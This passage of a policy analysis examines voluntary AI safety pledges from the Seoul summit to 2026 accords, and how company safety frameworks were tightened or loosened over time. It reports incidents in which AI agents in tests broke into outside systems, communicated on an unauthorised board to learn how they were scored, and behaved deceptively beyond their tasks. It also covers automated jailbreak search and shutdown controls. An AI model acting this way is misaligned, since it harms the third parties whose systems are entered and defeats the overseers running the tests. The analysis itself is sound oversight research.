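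The rush to publish before the Paris summit is some of the best evidence that a summit deadline affects AI companies. Without the deadline, Meta and Amazon probably wouldn't have published in the same week. But a company can meet a deadline by publishing a thin document. xAI released only a draft, which applied to future models, and promised a revised version within three months. The revision came out in August, more than three months late.

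The remaining eight signatories were still not on METR's list of companies with frameworks in December 2025: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI. Some, including IBM, have more general AI governance policies, but these are not the frameworks promised in the Seoul text. None of the eight faced any consequences. Mistral's case is especially awkward because its home country hosted the Paris summit.

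The Seoul promise to be open about models also led to a public dispute. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety document on the model about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its commitment. Google replied that it was keeping its promises. The campaign shows that politicians can use a voluntary AI pledge as the "hook" that Keohane and Oppenheimer described. But the commitment set no deadline for publishing safety documents, so each side could claim to be right.

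In Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union also agreed to work on common thresholds for severe AI risks and to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. The thresholds would have given all the company frameworks a shared limit, perhaps on how much help a model may give someone trying to make a biological weapon. The Paris summit produced none. France had turned the meeting into an "AI Action Summit", with more attention to investment and public benefits. About 60 countries signed a broad statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States and Britain refused to sign.

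The change of host may explain the lost thresholds as much as any disagreement about them. Each AI summit's host government chooses the agenda, and no permanent secretariat carries over unfinished work from the previous summit. The nuclear summits also moved between countries, but the same officials prepared all four around the same goal, and Obama was in office throughout.

### Chinese companies and New Delhi

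Few Chinese companies joined the Seoul commitments, but in December 2024 a Chinese industry alliance announced separate safety commitments from 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent. They promised to set up risk management teams, test models before release, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent and research the dangers of advanced AI. Much of this resembles the Seoul text. The main differences are that the companies set no thresholds and did not promise to hold back a model they could not make safe. They also had no summit deadline for publishing a framework, so outsiders have a harder time showing that a company has not kept its promises.

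The series moved to New Delhi in February 2026 as the "AI Impact Summit". Participation had recovered since Paris, and more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the final declaration. The summit focused even less on severe risks than its predecessors had. Leading companies agreed to share summaries of how people use their models and to improve testing in more languages. These steps are useful, particularly for India, but companies that had missed the Seoul deadline did not have to explain why. By the measures used for other regimes, the summits had gained participants but stopped making progress on their safety pledges.

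Other meetings have taken over some of the work. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes G7 leaders meeting AI executives at Évian, France, and the UN then opening its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva that July. With so many forums, a government or company can make a new promise at one without reporting on what it promised at another.

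### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Donald Trump's preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Microsoft and Amazon, which had both signed in 2023, did not sign this time.

The two-page accord deals almost entirely with how companies check themselves. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the companies agreed to four layers of control, from the engineers who monitor a model up to the board. At first, none of these layers had a deadline. On 3 December the companies met the White House task force on AI and agreed on five deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them in full.

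| Agreed on 29 September | Agreed on 3 December |
|---|---|
| Controls that monitor what models can do and how well they follow their developers' intentions, during training and use, and that stop them from breaking into other systems | Announce a roadmap and timeline by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether problems get fixed | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
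| An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board that hears from the teams and auditors and makes sure problems get fixed | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

The promise about breaking into other systems came from experience. Mascellino points out that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests. The 2023 commitments had mentioned cyber capabilities only as something to test for. Supporters of pledge and review hope for this sort of learning, although in this case it happened only after several break-ins.

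An internal team that reports to the board could also address the more ordinary failure of ignoring staff warnings. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models, raised months before its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Under the accord, someone outside the product teams would be responsible for noticing such warnings, and the board would be responsible for acting on them.

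The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it "a start". LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the December dates binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Stan reports that the pledges remain voluntary.

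A company has to hire an auditor by the end of December, but the audit itself has no deadline. The board committees will only "aim" to meet by the end of January, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. None of the five deadlines covers publishing what an auditor or a board finds.

Even so, the accord became more precise within ten weeks, which the 2023 commitments never did. The companies agreed to keep meeting to develop standards, and the government now has a task force that follows up. Trump calls it the Super Intelligence Force, and it began work in October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force told companies to report incidents and warned them that "a failure to take responsibility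 will not be tolerated". The 120 days will end in the first half of February 2027, depending on when the count started, shortly after the companies' last deadline.

### The Paris Call

Six weeks after the accord, Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, most of them by video, to agree on the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories made three commitments. First, they will build a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, and will publish their non-sensitive test results in a standard format in a shared public repository. Second, they accept responsibility for what they build or regulate. Third, they will share information about serious incidents, with early warning systems and confidential channels for whistleblowers.

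The list of signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies. The Government of the Netherlands' later *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Its nine companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Japanese company Sakana AI was on the first list but not the second.

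The text also changed slightly. The Canadian version calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch version and the French government's own release, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), add verification to that list. The addition is welcome, but the three commitments that follow do not specify who would verify what.

The United States did not sign, although its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Dutch list and the White House accord together cover most of the leading Western developers, but only Anthropic and OpenAI are on both, so few of these developers have made the same promises.

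Some of the developers' commitments go further than the accord. The developers promise to have "fail-safe mechanisms" that can shut down models they control, including during training and internal use. An outsider could test these mechanisms by asking for a drill. The developers also promise to disclose what their models can do and what risks they know of.

Other commitments are much weaker. Developers will support independent testing "where appropriate" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company could comply without changing anything. The signatories also recognise the value of better incident reporting and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. On McMahon's scale for human rights recommendations, most of these count as promises to continue or consider something, while a promise to hire an external auditor would be at the demanding end.

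The Paris Call also promises strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. What this requires of a company depends on its country, and many countries have no such standards for frontier AI yet. Stanciuc notes that the signatories agreed on no shared limits for risk, so the Paris Call still lacked the thresholds that ministers had promised for the 2025 Paris summit, 21 months earlier. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the text lacked teeth.

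### Two British efforts

In early December, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others signed another set of pledges in Britain, the Dumfries House Principles, named after the Scottish house where King Charles had gathered AI leaders two months earlier. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that hosts conferences, drafted the ten principles. LaCasse reports that developers agreed to build AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and that stays under human control, but that it is unclear how far the principles bind them. The king's ability to bring rival executives together has some value. But a pledge to make AI honest by design doesn't commit a developer to any date or particular piece of work, so these principles will be at least as hard to check as the vaguest commitments of 2023.

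The British government has a more ambitious plan. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that Britain would use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The United States and China both belong to the G20, so the Compact could include the two countries that matter most, neither of which signed the Paris Call. But the G20 works by consensus, which may weaken the text. Britain could avoid some of this by borrowing the nuclear summits' method, with a general statement for everyone and firmer pledges from the countries and companies willing to make them.

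### How the promises compare

The table sets the main promises side by side, on the features that seem to have helped the nuclear summits.

| | Dates | Named deliverables | Progress reports | Next meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear Security Summits** | Often the next summit | In many national pledges, such as removing all of a country's highly enriched uranium | National reports at the next summit | Every two years until 2016 |
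| **White House commitments, 2023** | None | Few | None on the commitments as a whole | None |
| **Seoul commitments, 2024** | February 2025 | A published safety framework | A general duty to publish, with no schedule | Later summits, with no duty to review the commitments |
| **White House accord, 2026** | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | A team, an auditor, a roadmap, minimum standards and a board meeting | To the company's board | Regular meetings, with no fixed schedule |
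| **Paris Call, 2026** | None | Shutdown mechanisms and a shared repository of test results | Test results in a standard format, with no schedule | None fixed |

Companies and governments have delivered most reliably when they had a date and a specific deliverable, as with the house gifts and the Seoul frameworks. Having to report at a later meeting also seems to affect whether they follow through after the deadline. After Paris, nobody at a later meeting asked the eight companies with missing frameworks to produce them, and the companies had little reason to hurry. This comparison covers only a handful of cases, and the promises differ in other ways too. Governments probably attach dates to promises they already expect to keep.

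The nuclear summits also had advantages that will be hard to reproduce at AI summits. The United States paid for many of the removals, and most countries had little use for the material they gave up. A frontier AI company's models are its main source of income, and no government has offered to compensate a company for delaying a release.

### What would test the accord by early 2027

Judging by what happened at the Seoul deadline, most of the six companies will probably announce a team, an auditor and a roadmap around the end of December. That would be weak evidence that the accord has changed anything, because OpenAI has had a board safety committee since 2024 and Anthropic already has an outside reviewer for its safety framework. Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, are better tests. If they create independent board committees on AI safety and give an outside auditor access for the first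 time, the accord will be the most likely reason.

The roadmaps will show how seriously the companies take the promise to control their models. A useful roadmap would list specific controls, such as cutting off a model's internet access during dangerous tests, with a date for each. The minimum standards due on 31 January are a harder test, because outsiders can compare them. If the six companies adopt one published set of standards, the accord will have produced the common format that the 2023 commitments lacked. Outsiders won't be able to tell whether the minimum is high or low if each company adopts its own standards and keeps them private.

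Researchers could score all this the way Wang and colleagues scored the 2023 commitments. Five deliverables from each of six companies make 30 items, each with a date. On 1 February, researchers could record which items are backed by public evidence and ask the companies about the rest, then repeat this in August. The White House could reduce their work by publishing its own list of what each company had done, as governments did for one another at the nuclear summits.

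The August score should also cover whether any auditor has finished an audit and whether a company has fixed a problem or delayed a model because of an audit, which the current deadlines leave out. Counting incidents would be a poor substitute. If companies report more cases of models getting into other systems in the first half of 2027, the controls may be failing, or the new teams may be noticing break-ins that would have been missed before.

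## Have AI companies' safety frameworks become stricter?

A company can rewrite its safety framework whenever it likes, so each version works as a round of pledges. Since 2023, companies have covered more threats, extended some rules to models that only their staff use, and published more about how they judge risk. Several have also loosened their promises to stop work when safeguards fall short. Yet in the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused training and held back models, although their published thresholds did not clearly require this.

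### Anthropic's policy until 2025

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It defined "AI Safety Levels", modelled on those that biology laboratories use for dangerous germs. Level 2 covered the models of the time, and Level 3 those that could substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed an early ability to act on their own. Anthropic promised to test its models at least every three months and to pause if a model reached a level before the matching safeguards were ready.

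A year later, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and reported several small lapses, including finishing one round of tests three days late and leaving basic methods for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step, out of some tests. The second version, in October 2024, lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six. Anthropic explained that the shorter deadline had led its teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality.

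The same version added a threshold for models that could speed up AI research, and Anthropic began writing formal reports on capabilities and safeguards. But the new version also replaced fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was well short of the threshold. A model that could copy itself and survive without human help now needed only more testing, where the old rules would have required stronger safeguards. SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates company frameworks, lowered Anthropic's grade from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5 because the new requirements were less specific.

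Anthropic relaxed its commitments twice in 2025, shortly before Level 3 took effect. In March, it dropped a promise to have the tests for each level ready by the time it built models at the level below. On 14 May, it decided that Level 3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders, such as employees capable of an elaborate theft. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of people reaching an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than a theft. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic made it only eight days before it had to meet the standard, when it applied Level 3 to a new model, Claude Opus 4.

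### What the February 2026 rewrite changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped that wording. It also moved protection against theft by states from the company's own commitments to a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

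Version 3.0 also dropped the lower of two thresholds for the automation of AI research, keeping only the higher one, a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Williams and Freund explain that under the old policy, a model reached the lower threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic, and the company then had to make a detailed case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic had announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming difficult and subjective. It therefore removed a rule that might soon have applied. In its favour, it had just published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage its work, which addressed some of the same issues.

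Version 3.0 also left out radiological and nuclear weapons, along with cyber operations, which Anthropic had been assessing without a formal threshold. The company did not explain why. Williams and Freund guess that it no longer thought these risks were likely to cause a catastrophe.

In return, Anthropic added three things:

- **A Frontier Safety Roadmap** of dated public goals. Anthropic grades its own progress and says the goals are "not hard commitments".
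- **Risk Reports** every three to six months. They cover public models and the riskier models that only staff use, estimate the overall level of risk, and explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify it.
- **Outside review** of a Risk Report, if it covers a model that has crossed the AI-research threshold and the public version leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to choose Anthropic's directors, can also demand a review.

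Karnofsky had another reason for the rewrite besides the argument that one company cannot make the world safe alone. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could place enormous burdens on Anthropic or even force a pause, so the company had an incentive not to admit it. The company may be more candid about a danger if admitting it has milder consequences.

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first, mainly because dropping the promise to pause made it more likely that Anthropic would release a model with unacceptable risks. A Risk Report that admits high risk and defends the release anyway would alarm people less than a pause. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker promises without the new reports. But they had never thought a pause likely, and concluded that it was better for Anthropic to admit this than to retain a promise it would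 not honour. They welcomed the information on unreleased models. They also valued Anthropic's explanations of its decisions to proceed, which no other frontier company published in a structured way.

Mowshowitz was harsher, and thinks Anthropic's policy now contains almost no meaningful commitments about when to release a model. Many of the recommended safeguards now take the form of a "strong argument" that a model is safe, and he objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as a good one.

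### How Anthropic has graded its goals

The table tracks the original goals up to 19 October 2026. It is based on the roadmap and *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of goals it has finished or changed.

| Goal | Target date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Report on how data retention affects the detection of misuse** | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March; no follow-up goal |
| **Start one to three ambitious security projects** | 1 April 2026 | Started two by 2 April; broadly finished their first stage by 30 September |
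| **Publish proposals for policymakers** | 1 July 2026 | Done by 8 July, in Anthropic's judgement |
| **Check models and training data against Claude's constitution, the public statement of its intended values** | 1 October 2026 | Partly done, then retired |
| **Find jailbreaks better than outside bounty hunters do** | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October |
| **Investigate attacks automatically** | 1 January 2027 | Under way |
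| **Keep and analyse central records of all critical AI development** | 1 January 2027 | Under way |
| **Improve security across the company** | 1 July 2027 | Under way; Anthropic added data centres |

The clearest success is the search for jailbreaks. Anthropic built an automated system and gave it the same eight questions as the bounty hunters who earn rewards for getting past the company's filters on biological weapons. The system attacked three generations of filters. It beat the best human entry in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. Anthropic designed the comparison and judged the result, but it had at least written down the test eight months earlier.

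Anthropic delayed the first phase of a project to find out what its work would look like on isolated networks with extreme security. In May it moved the deadline from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could work on more immediate security improvements. It later counted the project as broadly achieved, although it had put little work into the physical security that the original goal included.

The retired goal is the most doubtful case. Anthropic reports that it checked a sample of its training data against the constitution, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and stopped running the check routinely. It also tested its arguments about alignment less extensively than planned. Retiring the goal may have been sensible, but it left the alignment part of the roadmap with no dated goal, only a promise to keep the public constitution up to date.

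### A threshold met ahead of the safeguards

In the roadmap, Anthropic called it plausible that AI could automate or dramatically accelerate top-level research as soon as early 2027, and it expected to have met most of its goals by then. On 10 November 2026, it told investors that it had already met its threshold for AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which Anthropic says it based the decision on its general pace of progress and the models it expects to build, not on the performance of its existing models.

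Some of the safeguards that the policy lists for this threshold were not in place. The central records of AI development were not due until January, and Anthropic had retired its goal for alignment assessments three weeks earlier, with part of the work unfinished. Anthropic did not break a promise, because its current policy does not require the safeguards to be in place when the threshold is reached. The 2023 policy would have required a pause if a model reached a threshold before the corresponding safeguards were in place.

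The filing also exposed a gap in the new rules, which require an outside review only when a particular model crosses the threshold. A day before the filing, Anthropic had stated that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to have crossed it. The company can therefore meet the threshold without having a model that triggers the review. Anthropic says it is still evaluating the implications.

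The announcement gives some support to Karnofsky's prediction that Anthropic would be more candid if admitting it had reached a threshold had milder consequences. But securities law is another good explanation, because a company that hides an important risk from investors can face lawsuits. The company changed the relevant passage twice in the fifteen days after its first filing, and Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

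Outsiders had already disputed the company's assessment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, put the acceleration at less than double. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models in use on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated that the private version of the report implied a factor of 1.97, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards saying the threshold had "not yet" been crossed. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from METR's published findings that Anthropic had crossed it.

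This is a real check on the company's own judgement, because METR saw unpublished data and told the public that it partly disagreed. It had done the same under the previous version of the policy, in October 2025, when it reviewed a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had also published a lighter review of another section, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The policy did not automatically require either of the 2026 reviews. But readers cannot settle the disagreement for themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors.

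### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, graded models from low to critical on four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. The April 2025 version dropped persuasion from the main list, added AI self-improvement and described the necessary safeguards in more detail. It also let OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protections.

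OpenAI tightened its internal rules after the break-ins of summer 2026. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it introduced safety cases, which are evidence-backed written arguments that a model is safe enough for a particular use. A model now needs a review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release. Frontier training runs have no live internet access, and a central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The review before staff use is the most important addition, because the 2025 framework focused on release.

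Google DeepMind has broadened its framework with each version. In May 2024 it described the framework as exploratory. In February 2025 it recommended a security level for each threshold. That September it added harmful manipulation to the risks the framework covers, began to address models that might resist human control, and required safety reviews before large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. But Google has warned since February 2025 that its adoption of these measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

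Meta's first framework, in February 2025, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. In April 2026 Meta replaced it with a version that also covers loss of control, and began publishing safety reports on its most advanced models.

xAI started with a draft. Its finished version, in August 2025, included numerical limits, which few companies have. A model could be released only if it answered fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about weapons, and only if it lied in fewer than half the cases on a particular honesty test. Outsiders can check such limits easily, but the second one shows that a precise pledge can still be undemanding.

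| Company | Version | Stricter | Looser |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | 2.0, October 2024 | AI-research threshold; formal reports | Assessments every six months instead of three; fewer fixed tests |
| | 2.1–2.2, March–May 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes | No duty to prepare the next level's tests; sophisticated insiders excluded |
| | 3.0, February 2026 | Roadmap, Risk Reports, some outside review | No promise to pause; protection against states now only a recommendation |
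| | 3.1–3.4, April–July 2026 | Trust can demand outside review; Anthropic must disclose redactions | Fewer staff see full Risk Reports; narrower AI-research threshold |
| **OpenAI** | April 2025 | More detail on safeguards; AI self-improvement | Persuasion dropped; requirements can fall if rivals do less |
| | Internal rules, November 2026 | Safety cases; review before staff use | – |
| **Google DeepMind** | February 2025 | Recommended security levels | Adoption may depend on others |
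| | September 2025 | Manipulation; resistance to control; some internal use | – |
| **Meta** | April 2026 | Loss of control; safety reports | – |
| **xAI** | August 2025 | Final text with numerical limits | – |

A dash means only that no major loosening stands out. Participation grew from one company in September 2023 to twelve by the end of 2025. The frameworks have become broader and often more detailed, but the promises that would stop a company from building or releasing a model have become less demanding. Checking has improved most at Anthropic, largely through arrangements that go beyond its written minimum.

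### Scores against other industries

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares twelve companies' frameworks with practices from nuclear power, aviation and finance. It scores each framework on 65 criteria, which cover how the company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. Each score comes with supporting quotations and suggestions for improvement.

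The median company scored 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. This gap is some evidence against the theory of a race to the top, because most companies had not copied the practices that others already used to meet many of the criteria.

The gap between 54 and 100 per cent is harder to interpret. Aviation regulators can require that catastrophic failures happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours, because engineers have decades of data on how parts fail. AI companies have no comparable data on models that help people build weapons, so a precise limit on risk might imply more certainty than they have. They could still state what level of risk they would accept, but few do.

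The scores measure what companies have written down. A company could score well by filling gaps in its framework without changing how it tests its models, and one with good but unpublished security would score badly. A single set of scores also cannot show a trend. Researchers could find out whether the median has risen since 2023 by applying the same criteria to old versions of the frameworks, most of which are still public.

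### Followed, stretched and missed

Companies have sometimes applied the safeguards in their frameworks without definitive evidence that they were required. Anthropic did this with its Level 3 safeguards in May 2025. Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a model that could carry out tasks on a computer, as "High" in biology and added the required safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice build a weapon. These safeguards cost the companies some money and annoyed some users, but neither company had to withhold a product.

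The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model rated High for cyberattacks, in February 2026 without the protections against misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those protections only for models that could also work alone for long periods. Because OpenAI both wrote and interpreted the rule, outsiders could show that its reading was strained but could not overrule it.

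xAI provides the plainest failure. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, its most capable model at the time, while its framework was still an overdue draft. It published no safety results for the model until the following month. Researchers at rival companies criticised it publicly, but xAI did not withdraw the model, and the episode had no obvious effect on its business.

### The break-ins of summer 2026

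In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluators scored the test.

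*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four similar cases, in which Claude models broke into real systems. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had given the models internet access. Anthropic judged that the models had recklessly discounted signs that their environment was real.

The frameworks barely covered this kind of accident. OpenAI's main promises applied to releasing models, but its agents caused the damage in a test before release. Anthropic had removed cyber operations from its policy five months earlier. Its remaining threshold for misaligned models covers sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe more likely, which is much worse than breaking into a company. A framework focused on catastrophes can therefore miss smaller failures that are early signs of them.

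Both companies then paused some of their work. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week halt to some reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended outside cyber tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own cyber tests, and halted the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. By early September most training had resumed, but some high-risk exercises still needed a manual review or better monitoring. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed its pause only afterwards.

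OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. This time it stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to *Managing frontier AI risk*.

No published threshold obliged either company to stop. They probably stopped because of the damage to outsiders, the publicity and the fear of liability. California did not sue OpenAI over the attack until November, so the lawsuit itself cannot explain the pauses. Both companies also had a practical reason to stop, since neither could safely continue tests it had failed to contain. Even so, each company stopped some work for weeks without an agreement that its rivals would do the same, which is evidence against the strongest version of the claim that competition prevents a company from stopping alone. Neither case shows that a company would pause for months over a danger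 that had not yet hurt anyone.

### The shelved model and the delayed one

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) quotes OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

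This looks like a company enforcing a safety standard to its own detriment, but the standard was not one of the capability thresholds in its 2025 framework. The company may also have had a commercial reason to enforce it, because customers who let an agent act on their files do not want one that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, particularly two months after the attack on Hugging Face. A harder test would be a model that customers loved and whose only failing was that it endangered other people.

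Anthropic's decision in November comes closer to that test. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company postponed the public release of its newest model and limited its use by employees. Dario Amodei said that the filters against misuse were not yet good enough for a more capable model and that Anthropic also needed stronger monitoring. He said the company might extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January.

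Anthropic's framework may partly explain the delay. The company promises to maintain its protections against chemical and biological weapons, and releasing a stronger model with weak filters could break that promise. But Amodei was also concerned about hacking and unauthorised actions, for which the framework sets no threshold, and he did not say the framework required the delay.

Amodei also had a political motive. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation and described Anthropic's own actions as first steps towards following the proposals voluntarily. A company that has just delayed its own product can ask for such laws more credibly. Williams and Freund had made a similar argument about a pause.

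Amodei also thinks that restraint can benefit a company. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says that those companies then become much more interested in that practice. If he is right, a visible delay may help Anthropic hire, but this seems unlikely to outweigh six weeks of lost sales. The delay also came after Anthropic had sold its shares to the public, so it cannot have been meant to reassure buyers in that sale.

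Earlier in the year Anthropic had been less willing to hold back. According to The Next Web, Anthropic filed for a stock market listing on June 1, called for leading laboratories to slow down together on June 5, and released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. The model had filters against high-risk requests, so the release did not contradict the policy. The situation was different by November because Anthropic's models had broken into other people's systems.

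### Telling revision from retreat

Companies that loosen a safety commitment say they have learned something, and often they have. The timing of the changes is the best evidence of whether that is the real reason. If a company revises its commitments honestly, the changes should be spread over time and include both tightening and loosening. A company that is retreating will tend to loosen a rule just before it becomes burdensome to follow.

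Anthropic's record is mixed on this test. It excluded insiders from its security standard eight days before the standard applied, and it removed the lower AI-research threshold while it was struggling to show that its models were below that threshold. On 8 July 2026 it narrowed the remaining threshold, so that AI would have to speed up overall progress, not just offset a slowdown from other causes. METR thinks the company may have crossed the threshold by 15 July. Yet four months later Anthropic announced that it had met the narrower definition, and a company determined to avoid the threshold would not have announced that.

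Researchers could examine this more systematically by having raters who did not know the company or the date label each change as stricter, looser or neutral, then recording how soon the old rule would have applied. Anthropic publishes marked-up comparisons for many versions of its framework, and other companies' old texts are easy to find. If loosening clustered in the last few months before a rule took effect and tightening did not, retreat would be the better explanation. Researchers would also need to know when managers first saw the relevant test results, which only internal records can show.

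What replaces an old promise also matters. Longer intervals between tests are easier to defend if the tests improve, and a company could show that they have by running the old and new tests on the same model. Anthropic's Risk Reports are a weaker substitute for a promise to pause, because disclosing a danger to the public doesn't limit it. They would be a stronger one if a bad report had ever led Anthropic to withdraw or delay a model.

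The delayed model will soon provide evidence on this question. If Anthropic releases it in January, it could publish the standard that the filters failed in November, along with the new results. Without both, outsiders could not tell a safety decision from an ordinary delay. If the filters still fall short and Anthropic keeps waiting while OpenAI and Google release stronger models, that would be the best evidence so far that a company will make a large sacrifice for its own safety standard. The next Risk Report, due by February 2027, should also explain what changes now that Anthropic has met its AI-research threshold. If the only change is more reports, the threshold now describes progress but does little to restrain it.

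## Who could review AI developers, and with what access?

Many safety promises by AI companies concern things outsiders cannot see, such as how well a company guards its model weights and what its unreleased models can do. The people who can see these things mostly work for the company or need its permission for access. Everyone else must rely on public documents and released models. The table compares eight possible reviewers.

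| Reviewer | Who pays | What it can see | What it publishes | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Company staff and board** | The company | Everything | What the company chooses | Managers can stop a model or overrule the finding |
| **Rival companies** | The companies | Each other's released models, and whatever else they agree to share | Guidance and a few test results | Nothing by rule |
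| **Paid auditors** | The company they audit | What the contract allows | What the contract allows | The company decides what to fix and whether to rehire the auditor |
| **METR** | Donors; companies supply free use of their models | Public models, and internal data by agreement | Reports, sometimes with company redactions | Publicity |
| **Government institutes** | Taxpayers | Models that companies submit, often before release | Some results; the rest stays private | Advice to the company and the government |
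| **OECD reporting framework** | Governments | Companies' answers to a questionnaire | The answers | Nothing, since nobody grades them |
| **AI Safety Index** | Donors | Public documents and companies' answers to a survey | Grades with reasons | Publicity |
| **Hassabis's proposed standards body** | Mostly the industry | Frontier models before release | Not yet specified | At first nothing by rule; later, no release in the United States |

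### Insiders, rivals and auditors

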